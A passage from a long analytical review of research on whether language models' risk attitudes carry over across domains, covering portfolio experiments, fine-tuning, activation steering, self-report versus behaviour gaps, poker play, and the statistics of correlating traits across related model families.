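| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Every model is risk-averse, but β varies almost fourfold among them. The developer isn't a good guide to a model's risk aversion, because Google, Meta and OpenAI each have models that differ from one another by nearly a factor of two.

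Most models fail both checks badly, but their preferences are orderly in other ways. All twelve favour a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. When a model prefers portfolio A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

A model can keep ranking portfolios in the same order while the strength of its preference changes, because the order depends only on which score is higher. Suppose portfolio A scores 3 above portfolio B, so the model chooses A 95% of the time. Adding a worse third portfolio shrinks the gap to 1, and the model now chooses A over B only 73% of the time. It still prefers A, but if the gap had started at 1, the same drop of 2 would have reversed the preference.

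The instability matters most when two options are almost equally good. Buchanan and Foster presented pairs of portfolios to the seven open-weight models in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times, regardless of which portfolio was there. This never happened when one portfolio was better in every way. It happened in 14% of pairs that involved a tradeoff between return and risk, and in 42% of pairs that the model valued equally. Near-ties also reveal the most about a risk attitude, since a certainty equivalent is by definition a point of indifference. Buchanan and Foster reduce the problem by averaging over both orders when they estimate β.

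Low scores on the second check partly reflect decisiveness, because the check measures how much the gaps between a model's scores change, and larger gaps tend to change more. When the researchers trained copies of one model to have gaps one, two and four times as large, the score on the check fell from 0.95 to 0.86 and then 0.50. Gemma 4's 0.12 therefore doesn't prove that irrelevant options sway it more than they sway a hesitant model such as Llama 3.1 8B.

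Rewording is a bigger problem for comparisons between models. The researchers tested two other versions of the prompt on the open-weight models, one with synonyms and one in a compact format. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0058 with synonyms and to 0.00015, practically risk-neutral, in the compact format. The model went from the second most risk-averse of the seven to the least. Based on the published estimates, Kendall's tau is 0.43 between the original and synonym rankings, 0.24 between the original and compact rankings, and 0.05 between the synonym and compact rankings. Because the order of the models changes this much within one financial task, a ranking from a single wording is a poor basis for predicting their order in medicine.

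The models in this experiment had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, but four also took a version that asked for an explanation before the choice. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.009 to 0.005 and Ministral's from 0.011 to 0.006, while the other two became slightly more risk-averse. The estimated bias towards a position grew in size for all four, so reasoning didn't make these small models more consistent.

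### What earlier stages of training do

A pretrained model has only learned to continue text, so developers use instruction tuning to teach it to answer questions. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared the two stages for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They also tested two models that they appear to class as trained on human feedback: a mathematical version of Qwen and a version of Llama derived from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Those two differ from the others in much more than human feedback, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

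All six models scored between 23 and 28 on a 13-question test of risk tolerance that financial planners use, which puts them in the "average" band for people. The researchers describe the models as risk-neutral, but an average score on this test doesn't show risk neutrality. For example, one question offers a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option has by far the highest expected value, so a risk-neutral person would choose it and get the question's highest score for risk-taking.

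The models looked less alike when they chose between pairs of randomly generated lotteries. Wang and colleagues fitted many kinds of utility function to each model's choices and used the best one to predict its choices in new lotteries. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The predictions were right 70% of the time for pretrained Llama and 94% after instruction tuning. For Qwen, accuracy rose from 75% to 83%. Accuracy was 74% for the mathematical model and only 60% for the one derived from DeepSeek-R1.

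These results suggest that instruction tuning makes choices more regular, at least in these two families. They also complicate comparisons across domains. If no utility function predicts a model's choices between lotteries much better than chance, the model has no clear financial risk attitude to compare with its behaviour elsewhere, even if it scores 25 on a questionnaire.

### Training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

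Existing models differ in size, data and much else, so differences in their risk attitudes have many possible explanations. *AI as Decision-Maker* instead compared one model, Mistral 7B, with further-trained copies of itself. The paper trained each copy on 58 questions about harmlessness, 59 about helpfulness, 61 about honesty, or all 178. Each question came with a good and a bad answer. The training wasn't about investing, though some of the harmlessness questions contained the word "risk".

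Every trained version called itself risk-averse all 100 times. The table shows the average answers to the other questions at the original stakes.

| Mistral version | Self-rating | Risky bet | List of gambles | Index fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 6.28 | 5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmlessness | 6.27 | 3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpfulness | 7.02 | 4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honesty | 6.03 | 3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
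| All three | 4.05 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

Only the combined training clearly lowered all four scores. The helpfulness and honesty versions each put more money into the index fund than the original model did, even though both always described themselves as risk-averse. These results don't fit well with a general increase in caution.

The researchers also told each version to act as a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent. The results show a problem with the list of gambles, where an average of exactly 2.00 means the model always chose option B. When told to be risk-loving, the helpfulness version bet $8.62 of its $10 and gave the index fund 8.7 out of 10, but still picked B almost every time. The honesty version chose B whatever its instructions. Choosing B therefore looks like a habit rather than a dislike of risk.

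The version with all three kinds of training hardly responded to the instructions. It bet nothing under any of them, and its index fund score stayed between 3.4 and 3.9. Only its self-rating changed much, from 4.1 when told to be risk-averse to 6.2 when told to be risk-loving. The researchers take this as evidence that training for good behaviour creates caution that is hard to override. The instructions didn't raise the honesty version's bets either, but they did raise those of the harmlessness and helpfulness versions. Another possible explanation is that the combined training damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. After that training, Mistral's accuracy fell from 70% to 17% at recognising sentiment and from 33% to 10% on riddles, although its common-sense reasoning didn't change.

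Four other models went through the same combined training. The researchers estimate that a ten-point rise in a model's score on ethical questions reduces its risk-taking by 2% to 8%, depending on the task. The estimate is based on more than 2,000 answers per task, but from only five models. Mistral and Llama 3.1 8B account for most of the improvement in ethics scores, while GPT-4o's score fell slightly. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on a similar number of unrelated questions, which would show how much of the shift comes from the ethical content.

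Another test used a task that doesn't look like a gamble. The Mistral versions read 9,348 transcripts of calls between large American companies and their investors, and predicted whether each company would increase or cut its capital spending. On a scale from −1 (a substantial cut) to 1 (a substantial increase), the average prediction fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.001 after the combined training.

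*AI as Decision-Maker* presents this as caution carried over into forecasts, but a model's willingness to take risks shouldn't affect its estimate of what someone else plans to spend. The scoring also gives a zero to both "no change" and "no information is provided". At least half of the combined version's scores were exactly zero, so it may just have declined more often to make a prediction.

### Teaching a chosen risk attitude

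In other experiments, researchers train a risk attitude directly. Buchanan and Foster chose two values of β. For each value, they adjusted the weights of Llama 3.1 8B until the gap between its scores for two portfolios matched the gap that β implies. They then tested the model on pairs of portfolios not used in training.

The trained model's β was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. Both results are close to their targets, but the published standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals that exclude the targets, contrary to what the paper claims. Both targets are also well below the original model's 0.009, so training made the model bolder to different degrees but never more cautious. The experiment shows that training can control a model's choices between portfolios, but not whether the new attitude extends to anything else.

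Wang and colleagues first put up to 40 example choices into the prompt, which didn't bring the models closer to the intended risk attitude. They then trained the models on choices generated by a target utility function, using direct preference optimization, a method that teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Some targets were risk-averse and one was strongly risk-seeking. The trained models made the same choice as the target in 85% to 98% of new lotteries, and in 71% to 94% of lotteries with four options instead of two.

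The researchers next gave some of the trained models the shortened questionnaire by Blais and Weber, which asks about financial, health, recreational, ethical and social risks. The version trained to be risk-seeking reported the most financial risk-taking. The versions differed less in the other four domains. The researchers suggest that training on money lotteries mainly changed how the models treat financial risk.

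This is the most relevant training result for whether models share a risk attitude across tasks, and it suggests that they do to a limited extent. The result is preliminary, since the scores appear only in a chart, without a statistical test, and come from what the models report about themselves rather than from decisions about a patient or a journey.

The risk-seeking version also rated risky activities as less dangerous than the others did. A habit of giving higher numbers can't explain this, because it would have raised the danger ratings too. But the training lotteries had stated odds and contained no information about the dangers of everyday activities. Training may have made the model answer as a daring person would, both taking more risks and seeing less danger. Weber and colleagues found that differences in perceived risk explain much of the variation between people's behaviour in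 different domains, so researchers who measured only willingness to take risks could mistake this change in perception for a change in attitude.

### Why training is a stronger test than a correlation

If models that are cautious with investments also tend to be cautious with patients, the cause could be a shared risk attitude. Alternatively, some developers may train their models on careful financial advice and, separately, on careful medical advice. The two kinds of caution would then be correlated across models even if they were unconnected within each model.

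Training one copy of a model on investments avoids this problem. The copy and the original have the same developer, size and earlier training, and neither has been trained on new medical advice. If training the copy to invest more cautiously also makes it more cautious with patients, the training must have changed something that affects both tasks. The evidence is stronger if copies trained to be bolder move in the opposite direction, and if stronger training has a larger effect.

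The common factor could still be a greater reluctance to act, or a learned habit of giving the kind of answer that earned approval in training, such as the option that sounds responsible, rather than an attitude to uncertainty. In most tests, all three would lead to the same choice. Researchers can separate them with cases in which not acting is riskier. For example, a patient could either have a treatment with a known, moderate benefit or wait, with an even chance of recovering fully or getting much worse. A model that dislikes uncertainty would choose the treatment, whereas a model that is merely reluctant to intervene would wait.

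Habits tied to the answer format are easier to detect. If the researchers had reversed the list of gambles for Mistral, so that B became one of the riskiest options, a cautious model would have switched to E, while a model that habitually chose B would have stayed there. Training a copy on the same questions with randomly assigned answers would show how the format alone affects the model's choices.

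A failed transfer would be harder to interpret. Training on thousands of similar lotteries can teach a narrow rule for lotteries without changing whatever makes the model cautious elsewhere, so the original model might still have had a single attitude across domains. A successful transfer would show that one change can shift behavior on several tasks together, but not that such a change explains why existing models differ. Researchers could test this by checking whether the tasks that shift together in training also correlate across models.

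## Whether answers to risk questions predict actions

Most experiments so far asked models what they would choose, and their answers had no consequences. A hospital or bank needs to know what a model will do when it is working, and there is little evidence that the answers predict this. The most direct test, on four small open-weight models, changed what the models reported about their risk-taking without changing how they played risky games. Other studies found similar gaps between what models say they prefer and what they do, but few measured risk attitudes.

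### A questionnaire for twelve models

In *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* (Cognitive Science Society conference, 2025), Zeng, Liang and colleagues gave twelve models a 50-question version of Weber and colleagues' questionnaire. Its items include smoking a pack of cigarettes a day and putting a tenth of one's annual income into a speculative stock. Each domain has ten questions and is scored from 20 (the lowest rating on every question) to 100. The models averaged 70 for recreation, 66 for social life, 55 for finance, 33 for health and 22 for ethics, so their willingness to take risks depended heavily on the domain.

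The models' ranking was more consistent. The paper doesn't report correlations between domains, but the ones below are calculated from its published scores for the twelve models.

| | Social | Recreation | Finance | Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recreation | 0.60 | | | |
| Finance | 0.06 | 0.66 | | |
| Health | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.83 | |
| Ethics | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

The ten correlations average 0.52, compared with 0.26 and 0.44 for the two groups of students who took versions of this questionnaire. With twelve models, unrelated scores would produce a correlation beyond ±0.58 about one time in twenty, but six of the ten are beyond that range. The correlation of 0.83 between finance and health looks especially promising for predicting medical caution from financial caution.

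Every question asks about a risky act, so a model that tends to pick higher numbers will score higher in every domain. The ethics scores also vary little. Five models gave the lowest possible rating to all ten ethical questions, and three of the others account for most of the variation. Zeng and colleagues also wrote a longer questionnaire with 106 unethical acts. ERNIE 3.5, one of those five models, scored below three GPT models on the short questionnaire but above them on the long one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to answer the long version.

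Six of the models answered the original questionnaire five times, and no model's total varied by more than 6 points. Changing the role a model answered in could have a much larger effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38.4 as itself, 41.2 as a woman and 58.8 as a man. The 20.4-point difference between its scores as itself and as a man is nearly as large as the 23-point gap between the most cautious and the boldest of the twelve models.

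The study didn't compare any of these scores with behaviour, and for many questions it's hard to see how anyone could. A model can't smoke and has no annual income, so its answers to questions about these don't predict anything it might do. In people, questionnaires about risk correlated only 0.06 with laboratory tasks, so we can't assume that a model's scores predict its behaviour even where a comparison is possible. There may also be few differences between models to predict, since Hartley, Hamill and colleagues found in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* that most of the models they tested were risk-neutral.

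### Changing self-descriptions and behaviour separately

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared models' descriptions of their own personalities with their behaviour in five tasks, including a card game that measures risk-taking, and found that the descriptions predicted behaviour poorly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) instead asked models about their intentions for one specific task and kept the answers visible while they did it. Under these conditions, self-reports did predict behaviour within each model. However, a model that can see its earlier answer may act in line with it regardless of its attitude to risk.

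In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the questions and the games separate. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers, called a vector, to a model's internal state while it processes text. To build a vector, they typically record the internal state while the model processes text about a daring person and then about a cautious one, and subtract one average from the other. They can then add the same vector at the same strength when the model answers a questionnaire and when it plays a game. If one internal attitude produces both the answers and the play, a vector that captures it should change both.

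The researchers tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B on the card game, the balloon game, Blais and Weber's risk questionnaire and a general personality questionnaire. They counted an effect only if it was well outside the range that random vectors produced. The table shows how often each kind of vector met this standard across combinations of model, vector and test.

| Source of the vector | Changed play | Changed self-description |
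| --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptions of a person's character | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

The vectors from character descriptions made the models describe themselves as more or less daring but never changed how they played, even when the vectors were made up to eight times as strong. The vectors from the models' own choices changed play strongly but hardly affected the questionnaire answers.

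Instructions appeared to change both the models' answers and their play, but much of the effect on play came from cues other than risk, such as the size of numbers. For example, one instruction told the model to flip as many cards as possible, which teaches it to prefer large numbers as well as risk. When the researchers removed the parts of the vectors associated with such cues, the vectors from instructions kept only 32% of their effect on play, compared with 74% for the vectors from the models' own choices.

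The most telling result about consistency across tasks is that a vector built from a model's choices in one of the two games kept only 7% of its effect in the other. In both games, the model decides how far to push for a reward before a loss, and switching between them doesn't change the domain, as a move from money to medicine would. The vectors therefore captured something largely specific to one game.

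The researchers also combined vectors so that one pushed a model's play towards risk while the other pushed its self-description towards caution, or the reverse. Play and self-description moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A questionnaire would have been misleading about how these altered models played, but this doesn't show how often ordinary models have the same mismatch.

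Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that separate internal directions control self-description and behaviour, because the vectors that change each one are nearly perpendicular. This is limited evidence, since many perpendicular vectors can produce the same behaviour. Their paper cites a search that found over 800 perpendicular vectors that each made a model write code. The character vectors also failed to change how the model played. That result doesn't depend on the angle between vectors, but it could mean that the character vectors captured how people write about daring rather than any attitude of the model's own.

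The test measured risk directly and examined the link within each model by changing the model and observing the effects, so it doesn't show whether models that score higher on a questionnaire also gamble more. Four models would be too few to find out. All four are small, and the researchers read each decision from next-token probabilities rather than letting the model reason or play a full game. Further training might have a broader effect than steering. The paper cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which training on risky choices led models to describe themselves as risk-seeking.

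### Preferred outcomes as incentives

A model can also make orderly choices that have no effect on its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from one country or another, or funding one of two policies. For each model, they fitted a value to every outcome, so that the larger the gap between two values, the more reliably the model chose the outcome with the higher value. The values predicted choices not used in the fitting, with an average accuracy of 0.944.

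They then had the models write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. One version used an outcome from the top third of the model's earlier ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair of texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

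If the preferences motivated the models, the texts written for preferred outcomes should have been better. Those texts won 51.2% of the 8,400 comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), after accounting for ties and weighting the conditions equally. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. Preferred outcomes also did not lead to better work than promising no outcome.

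The models could have written better texts, and the judges could have noticed. When the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, the texts won 76.8% of the time, with a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Consequences also mattered sometimes, as texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no cause.

This study tested the link within each model, but it didn't measure risk. Its result suggests that a curve could predict a model's choices between gambles almost perfectly without describing anything that guides its other behaviour, but it doesn't show that risk attitudes fail to transfer. Writing a better essay takes effort, whereas a risk attitude affects which option a model chooses, and preferences may carry over more easily to other choices than to effort. Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues (2026)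 in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

A closer test for risk would first estimate a model's certainty equivalent for an even chance of 20 tokens or none, which is the number of sure tokens the model values as much as the gamble. It would then give the model a programming job with two approaches, one that reliably fixes 8 faults and one that has an even chance of fixing 20 or none. If the certainty equivalent is below 8, the model should choose the reliable approach, provided its risk attitude carries over and each fault matters equally.

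### How the options for answering change the gap

The size of the gap between models' answers and actions depends partly on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared 24 models' stated rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with rankings inferred from their choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. They calculated the rank correlation between each model's two rankings.

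In the usual procedure, the model must pick one of two values. The researchers also let it answer that both were equally important or that it depends. When they allowed these neutral answers only in the questions about values, and ignored them when making the ranking, the correlations rose, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, many models' correlations fell to around zero or below.

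The first change seems to remove weak preferences that look real when models are forced to choose, but it leaves less evidence for the ranking. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so a model that gave neutral answers to 90% of them would leave only 12 pairs to rank all sixteen. Models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the questions about values. The researchers excluded models above 99%, but a correlation can still be based on a small and unusual selection of answers.

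The comparison was within models and, despite the name of the dataset, AIRiskDilemmas, concerned moral priorities rather than attitudes to risk. The same problem could affect risk questions, because most experiments with gambles also force a choice. A model with no clear preference between 8 sure tokens and a gamble must still pick one, and may pick whichever comes first. Comparing that answer with an action may then show a gap even though the model had no attitude to risk. Allowing the model to express indifference would help, but researchers would have to report how many definite answers remain. If a model answers "it depends" to nearly every question, too few remain to show that its words match its actions.

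Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own ranking of values into its instructions. This rarely helped with the dilemmas and often reduced the correlation, which fell consistently for the Claude models.

### Stated costs and medical decisions

A model's medical decision depends on the probability it assigns to an illness and on how heavily it weighs each possible mistake. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two factors in four diagnostic tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. It tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

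In separate conversations, each model estimated the probability that a patient had the condition and decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The researchers then found the costs that best explained its decisions:

expected cost of diagnosing = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

expected cost of ruling out = p × cost of a missed illness

Here p is the model's own probability that the patient has the illness. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for any deferral. The model gets the lowest expected penalty by ruling out the illness when p is below 12.5%, diagnosing it when p is above 50%, and deferring in between. If the penalty for a missed illness is 9 instead, the lower threshold falls to about 5.6%. When p is 10%, a model that uses a penalty of 4 would therefore rule out the illness, while a model that uses 9 would defer.

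Unlike the danger ratings in Sun and colleagues' triage task, a probability has a definite meaning, and the researchers could compare it with reference probabilities from patient data or from networks that clinicians specified. Their main results also held when they changed how they asked for the probability.

The models' decisions were substantially but imperfectly consistent with their beliefs and the costs inferred from their decisions. But all the models had difficulty describing those costs when asked and adopting different ones when instructed. The inferred costs described the models' behaviour much better than the costs they reported. A hospital that wants to know how a model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm should therefore observe its diagnoses rather than ask it, and should check that the model follows any instruction about costs.

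The study tested these links within individual models and only in medicine. It also didn't isolate risk attitude, since a risk-neutral model can look cautious when some errors are worse than others, as in the earlier triage task. The method treats a model's choices as attempts to minimize expected loss, so any aversion to uncertainty would change the fitted losses. A model that often defers might be averse to uncertainty, or it might just assign a small loss to deferring.

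### Choices in social dilemmas

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether models' answers predict how they play games with others. Several language models took 15 established choice tests and played three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. In a public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a shared benefit. In a common-pool resource game, players share a resource that they can exhaust. In a collective-risk dilemma, players must contribute enough together to avoid a possible disaster. The models took on 24 personas with different priorities.

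The researchers estimated how much weight a model gave to its own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment, both from the choice tests and from each game. They also allowed for imperfect decisions, since a model might contribute little because it is selfish, plans only one round ahead, or repeats its last move. Treating all three as selfishness would misrepresent its preferences.

The preferences measured in the choice tests didn't consistently predict behaviour in the games. But estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others, so a model's actions seem to predict its other actions better than its answers do. This may be partly because all three games reward planning ahead and involve a trade-off between private gain and shared outcomes.

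The comparison was within models and their personas, and none of the four preferences is an attitude to risk. The choice tests therefore produced no risk parameter to compare with one from the games, even in the collective-risk dilemma. A model's generous contributions in that game may reflect a preference for protecting the group or the environment, or a prediction that others will contribute too little. To isolate risk attitude, researchers could vary the probability of disaster while keeping the other players' contributions fixed, and compare the model's response with its choices between ordinary gambles.

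### Playing poker against different opponents

In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed a longer series of actions as six models played no-limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet all their chips. They measured how often each model voluntarily put chips into the pot before the first shared cards appeared (participation) and how often it raised the bet at that stage (escalation).

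Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of itself. GPT-5.4 was the boldest, with about 45% participation and 21% escalation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro were in the middle. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro were the most cautious, with about 18% to 23% participation.

Four of the six models showed no significant change in either measure when they played against each other instead of copies of themselves. GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini became more cautious. This is good evidence of stable playing styles, although it covers only these two line-ups.

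The researchers then raised the forced bet, known as the big blind, from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200, while each player still started with 1,000. The table shows the average change in percentage points with each increase.

| Model | Participation | Escalation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −3.9 | −2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.8 | −3.1 |
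| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −4.7 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.3 | −3.7 |

Most models played fewer hands as the forced bets grew, but Gemini hardly reacted. DeepSeek's participation fell by about 12 points over the three increases, which would put it well below Gemini's. How the models rank by participation therefore depends on the stakes, even within poker. Most models also became more cautious when the researchers reduced only the model's own chips, and Gemini again hardly did.

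Participation depends on more than risk attitude. A risk-neutral player also folds weak hands, so a low participation rate can reflect a stricter view of which hands are worth playing. Larger forced bets raise both the prize and the cost of competing for it, and a player with few chips needs a different strategy. GPT-5.4 won 31% of hands at the mixed table and Gemini won 8%, but without knowing how many chips each model lost, we can't tell whose style was more profitable. The models had instructions to consider their position and the odds, but none to maximize their winnings.

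The study also included no separate risk questions, so it didn't test whether answers predict actions, either within a model or across models. It compared the same models under different poker conditions. Changing the opponents leaves the rules, the possible actions and the meaning of a chip the same. A model that has learned from poker books to fold most hands would look cautious against any opponent, but that habit wouldn't help it decide whether to send a patient home. Testing consistency across domains requires giving the same models tasks outside poker.

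The results can be roughly compared with Sun and colleagues' because both studies tested models from five of the same developers. Among these, OpenAI's model was the boldest in triage, investment, navigation and poker. Anthropic's was more cautious than Google's, Alibaba's and DeepSeek's in triage, investment and navigation, but bolder than all three in poker. The poker study used newer versions, so the reversal could come from the updates rather than the change of domain.

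## How many models and tasks a claim requires

Most of the studies described so far tested between four and twelve models on a handful of tasks. Whether that is enough depends on the claim. A hospital choosing among six models needs to test only those six, but on many medical tasks. Testing whether models that are cautious with money also tend to be cautious with patients requires dozens of models, because the claim is about models in general. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) similarly recommends treating results from very few models as descriptions of those models only.

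### How precise a correlation is

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true correlations that fit the data reasonably well. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a way to calculate it by converting the correlation r to a scale on which chance errors roughly follow a bell curve:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The standard error of Fisher's z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. Suppose caution in investment and caution in medicine have a correlation of 0.8 across six models. Then z is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.577, so the 95% interval for z is 1.10 ± 1.96 × 0.577, or −0.03 to 2.23. Converting the ends back gives correlations from −0.03 to 0.98, so the data would be consistent with anything from no relationship to a nearly perfect one.

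| Correlation found | Models | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 6 | −0.03 to 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 9 | −0.11 to 0.90 |
| 0.83 | 12 | 0.49 to 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 0.02 to 0.53 |

The third row shows the actual correlation between finance and health in the questionnaire that Zeng and colleagues gave to twelve models. The correlation is clearly above zero if the models are independent.

Researchers planning a study usually aim for 80% power, which means that they would detect a true correlation of a given size four times out of five. The number of models they need is about

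n = (2.80 / z)² + 3

By this calculation, a study needs 29 models to detect a correlation of 0.5, 85 for 0.3 and 194 for 0.2. People's risk attitudes in different domains typically correlate at 0.2 to 0.45, so detecting a similarly weak tendency in models would require a large study.

Small studies also exaggerate the correlations they detect. With six models, a correlation is statistically significant only if its magnitude exceeds 0.81. If the true correlation is 0.3, about 8% of such studies will find a significant positive correlation, and it will always be at least 2.7 times the true value.

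### Why related models count for less

These calculations assume that the models are independent. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and sometimes weights. If a developer trains all its models to be cautious in both financial and medical decisions, five of them will have similar scores on both. Counting them as five separate pieces of evidence that the two kinds of caution go together could overstate the evidence, because all five may reflect one company's policy.

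For families of equal size, the loss of information is approximately

variance factor = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ₁ × ρ₂

where m is the number of models per family, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the within-family correlations on the two measures. A within-family correlation is 0 if relatives are no more alike than other models and 1 if they are identical. With 50 models in ten families of five and a within-family correlation of 0.6 on both measures, the factor is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6 × 0.6 = 2.44. The 50 models are therefore worth about 50/2.44 ≈ 20 independent ones, and the interval for a correlation of 0.3 widens from 0.02–0.53 to between −0.16 and 0.65.

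This is related to the design effect, which Kish introduced in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026). For an average, the factor would be 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6 = 3.4. The factor for a correlation is smaller because family resemblance distorts a correlation only if it affects both measures.

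Testing more models from the same ten families helps very little, while testing models from new families helps much more. Even with an unlimited number of models from those ten, the effective sample size would never exceed 10/0.36, or about 28.

It's unclear how alike related models are in their risk attitudes. From the portfolio experiment by Buchanan and Foster, we can estimate a within-developer correlation of about 0.4 for risk aversion. But without Ministral 3 8B, the most risk-averse of the twelve models and the only one from its developer, the estimate drops almost to zero. On other measures, related models can differ widely. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models and scored each model on the dimension along which the models differed most. GPT-5.4 Pro had the lowest score,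 −10.3, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and the highest score was 8.1.

Models from different developers aren't fully independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen small models made rough numerical estimates, and their errors correlated at about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Errors weren't detectably more similar within a model family than across families.

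These figures concern errors on individual questions, so they don't belong in the formula above. A habit that every model shares to the same degree moves all the points on the chart together and leaves the correlation unchanged. But a habit that only some models share can change the correlation, and grouping models by developer may not show which ones share it.

### Ways to allow for families

The simplest remedy is to average the models in each family and correlate the averages. Ten families then give ten points, and only a correlation stronger than 0.63 is significant. This wastes information, since the 50 models in the example were equivalent to about 20 independent ones. It also can't show whether the pattern holds within families, for instance whether a developer's most cautious model on investment tasks is also its most cautious on medical triage.

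A multilevel model keeps all the data and splits each language model's score into a part shared by its family and a part specific to that model. Linguists use this method because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) uses it to test whether a language's use of prefixes and suffixes is related to whether it puts words such as "in" before or after a noun. The multilevel model fits the data far better than one that treats languages as independent, and it shows a clear correlation across language families. But it can't determine whether the correlation also holds within families. A study with three to five language models per developer could easily have the same problem.

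Biologists often go further and use the whole family tree. The method goes back to a 1985 paper by Joseph Felsenstein and compares close relatives. Suppose two models come from the same base model, and one is more cautious than the other in both investment and medicine. The differences arose after the models separated, so their common ancestry can't explain why the two differences occur together. Each such pair provides a separate test. When the tree is uncertain, researchers can repeat the analysis on many plausible trees. *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021) does this with 1,000 trees of related languages.

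Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, built such trees for 111 open and 45 closed language models. They measured how similar two models were by how often both continued the same fragments of text in the same way. The trees largely reproduced the known model families. They also used the similarities to predict benchmark scores for a family they had left out, and the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.68 on average. They didn't use the trees to correct a correlation between two traits, but that would be a natural next step for research on risk attitudes.

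The biological analogy has limits. The common ancestor of two species is usually extinct, but Mistral 7B is still available, as are the models that developers built from it. Developers also merge models or train one on the output of another, so a branching tree may not represent how models are related. *Evaluating Phylogenetic Comparative Methods under Reticulate Evolutionary Scenarios* (2026) addresses the equivalent problem in biology.

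Repeating the analysis without each model family in turn is a useful check with any of these methods. Contreras (2026) did this for 17 developers and five dimensions of self-description in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Most dimensions barely changed, but the wordiness dimension became much less recognisable without OpenAI's four models.

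Statistical corrections can't make up for real differences between model families. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that pooling families improves precision but averages over those differences. For example, a positive correlation among one developer's models and a negative one among another's could combine to give a correlation near zero.

### Measurement error and wording

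Noise weakens a correlation across models, just as it does across people:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

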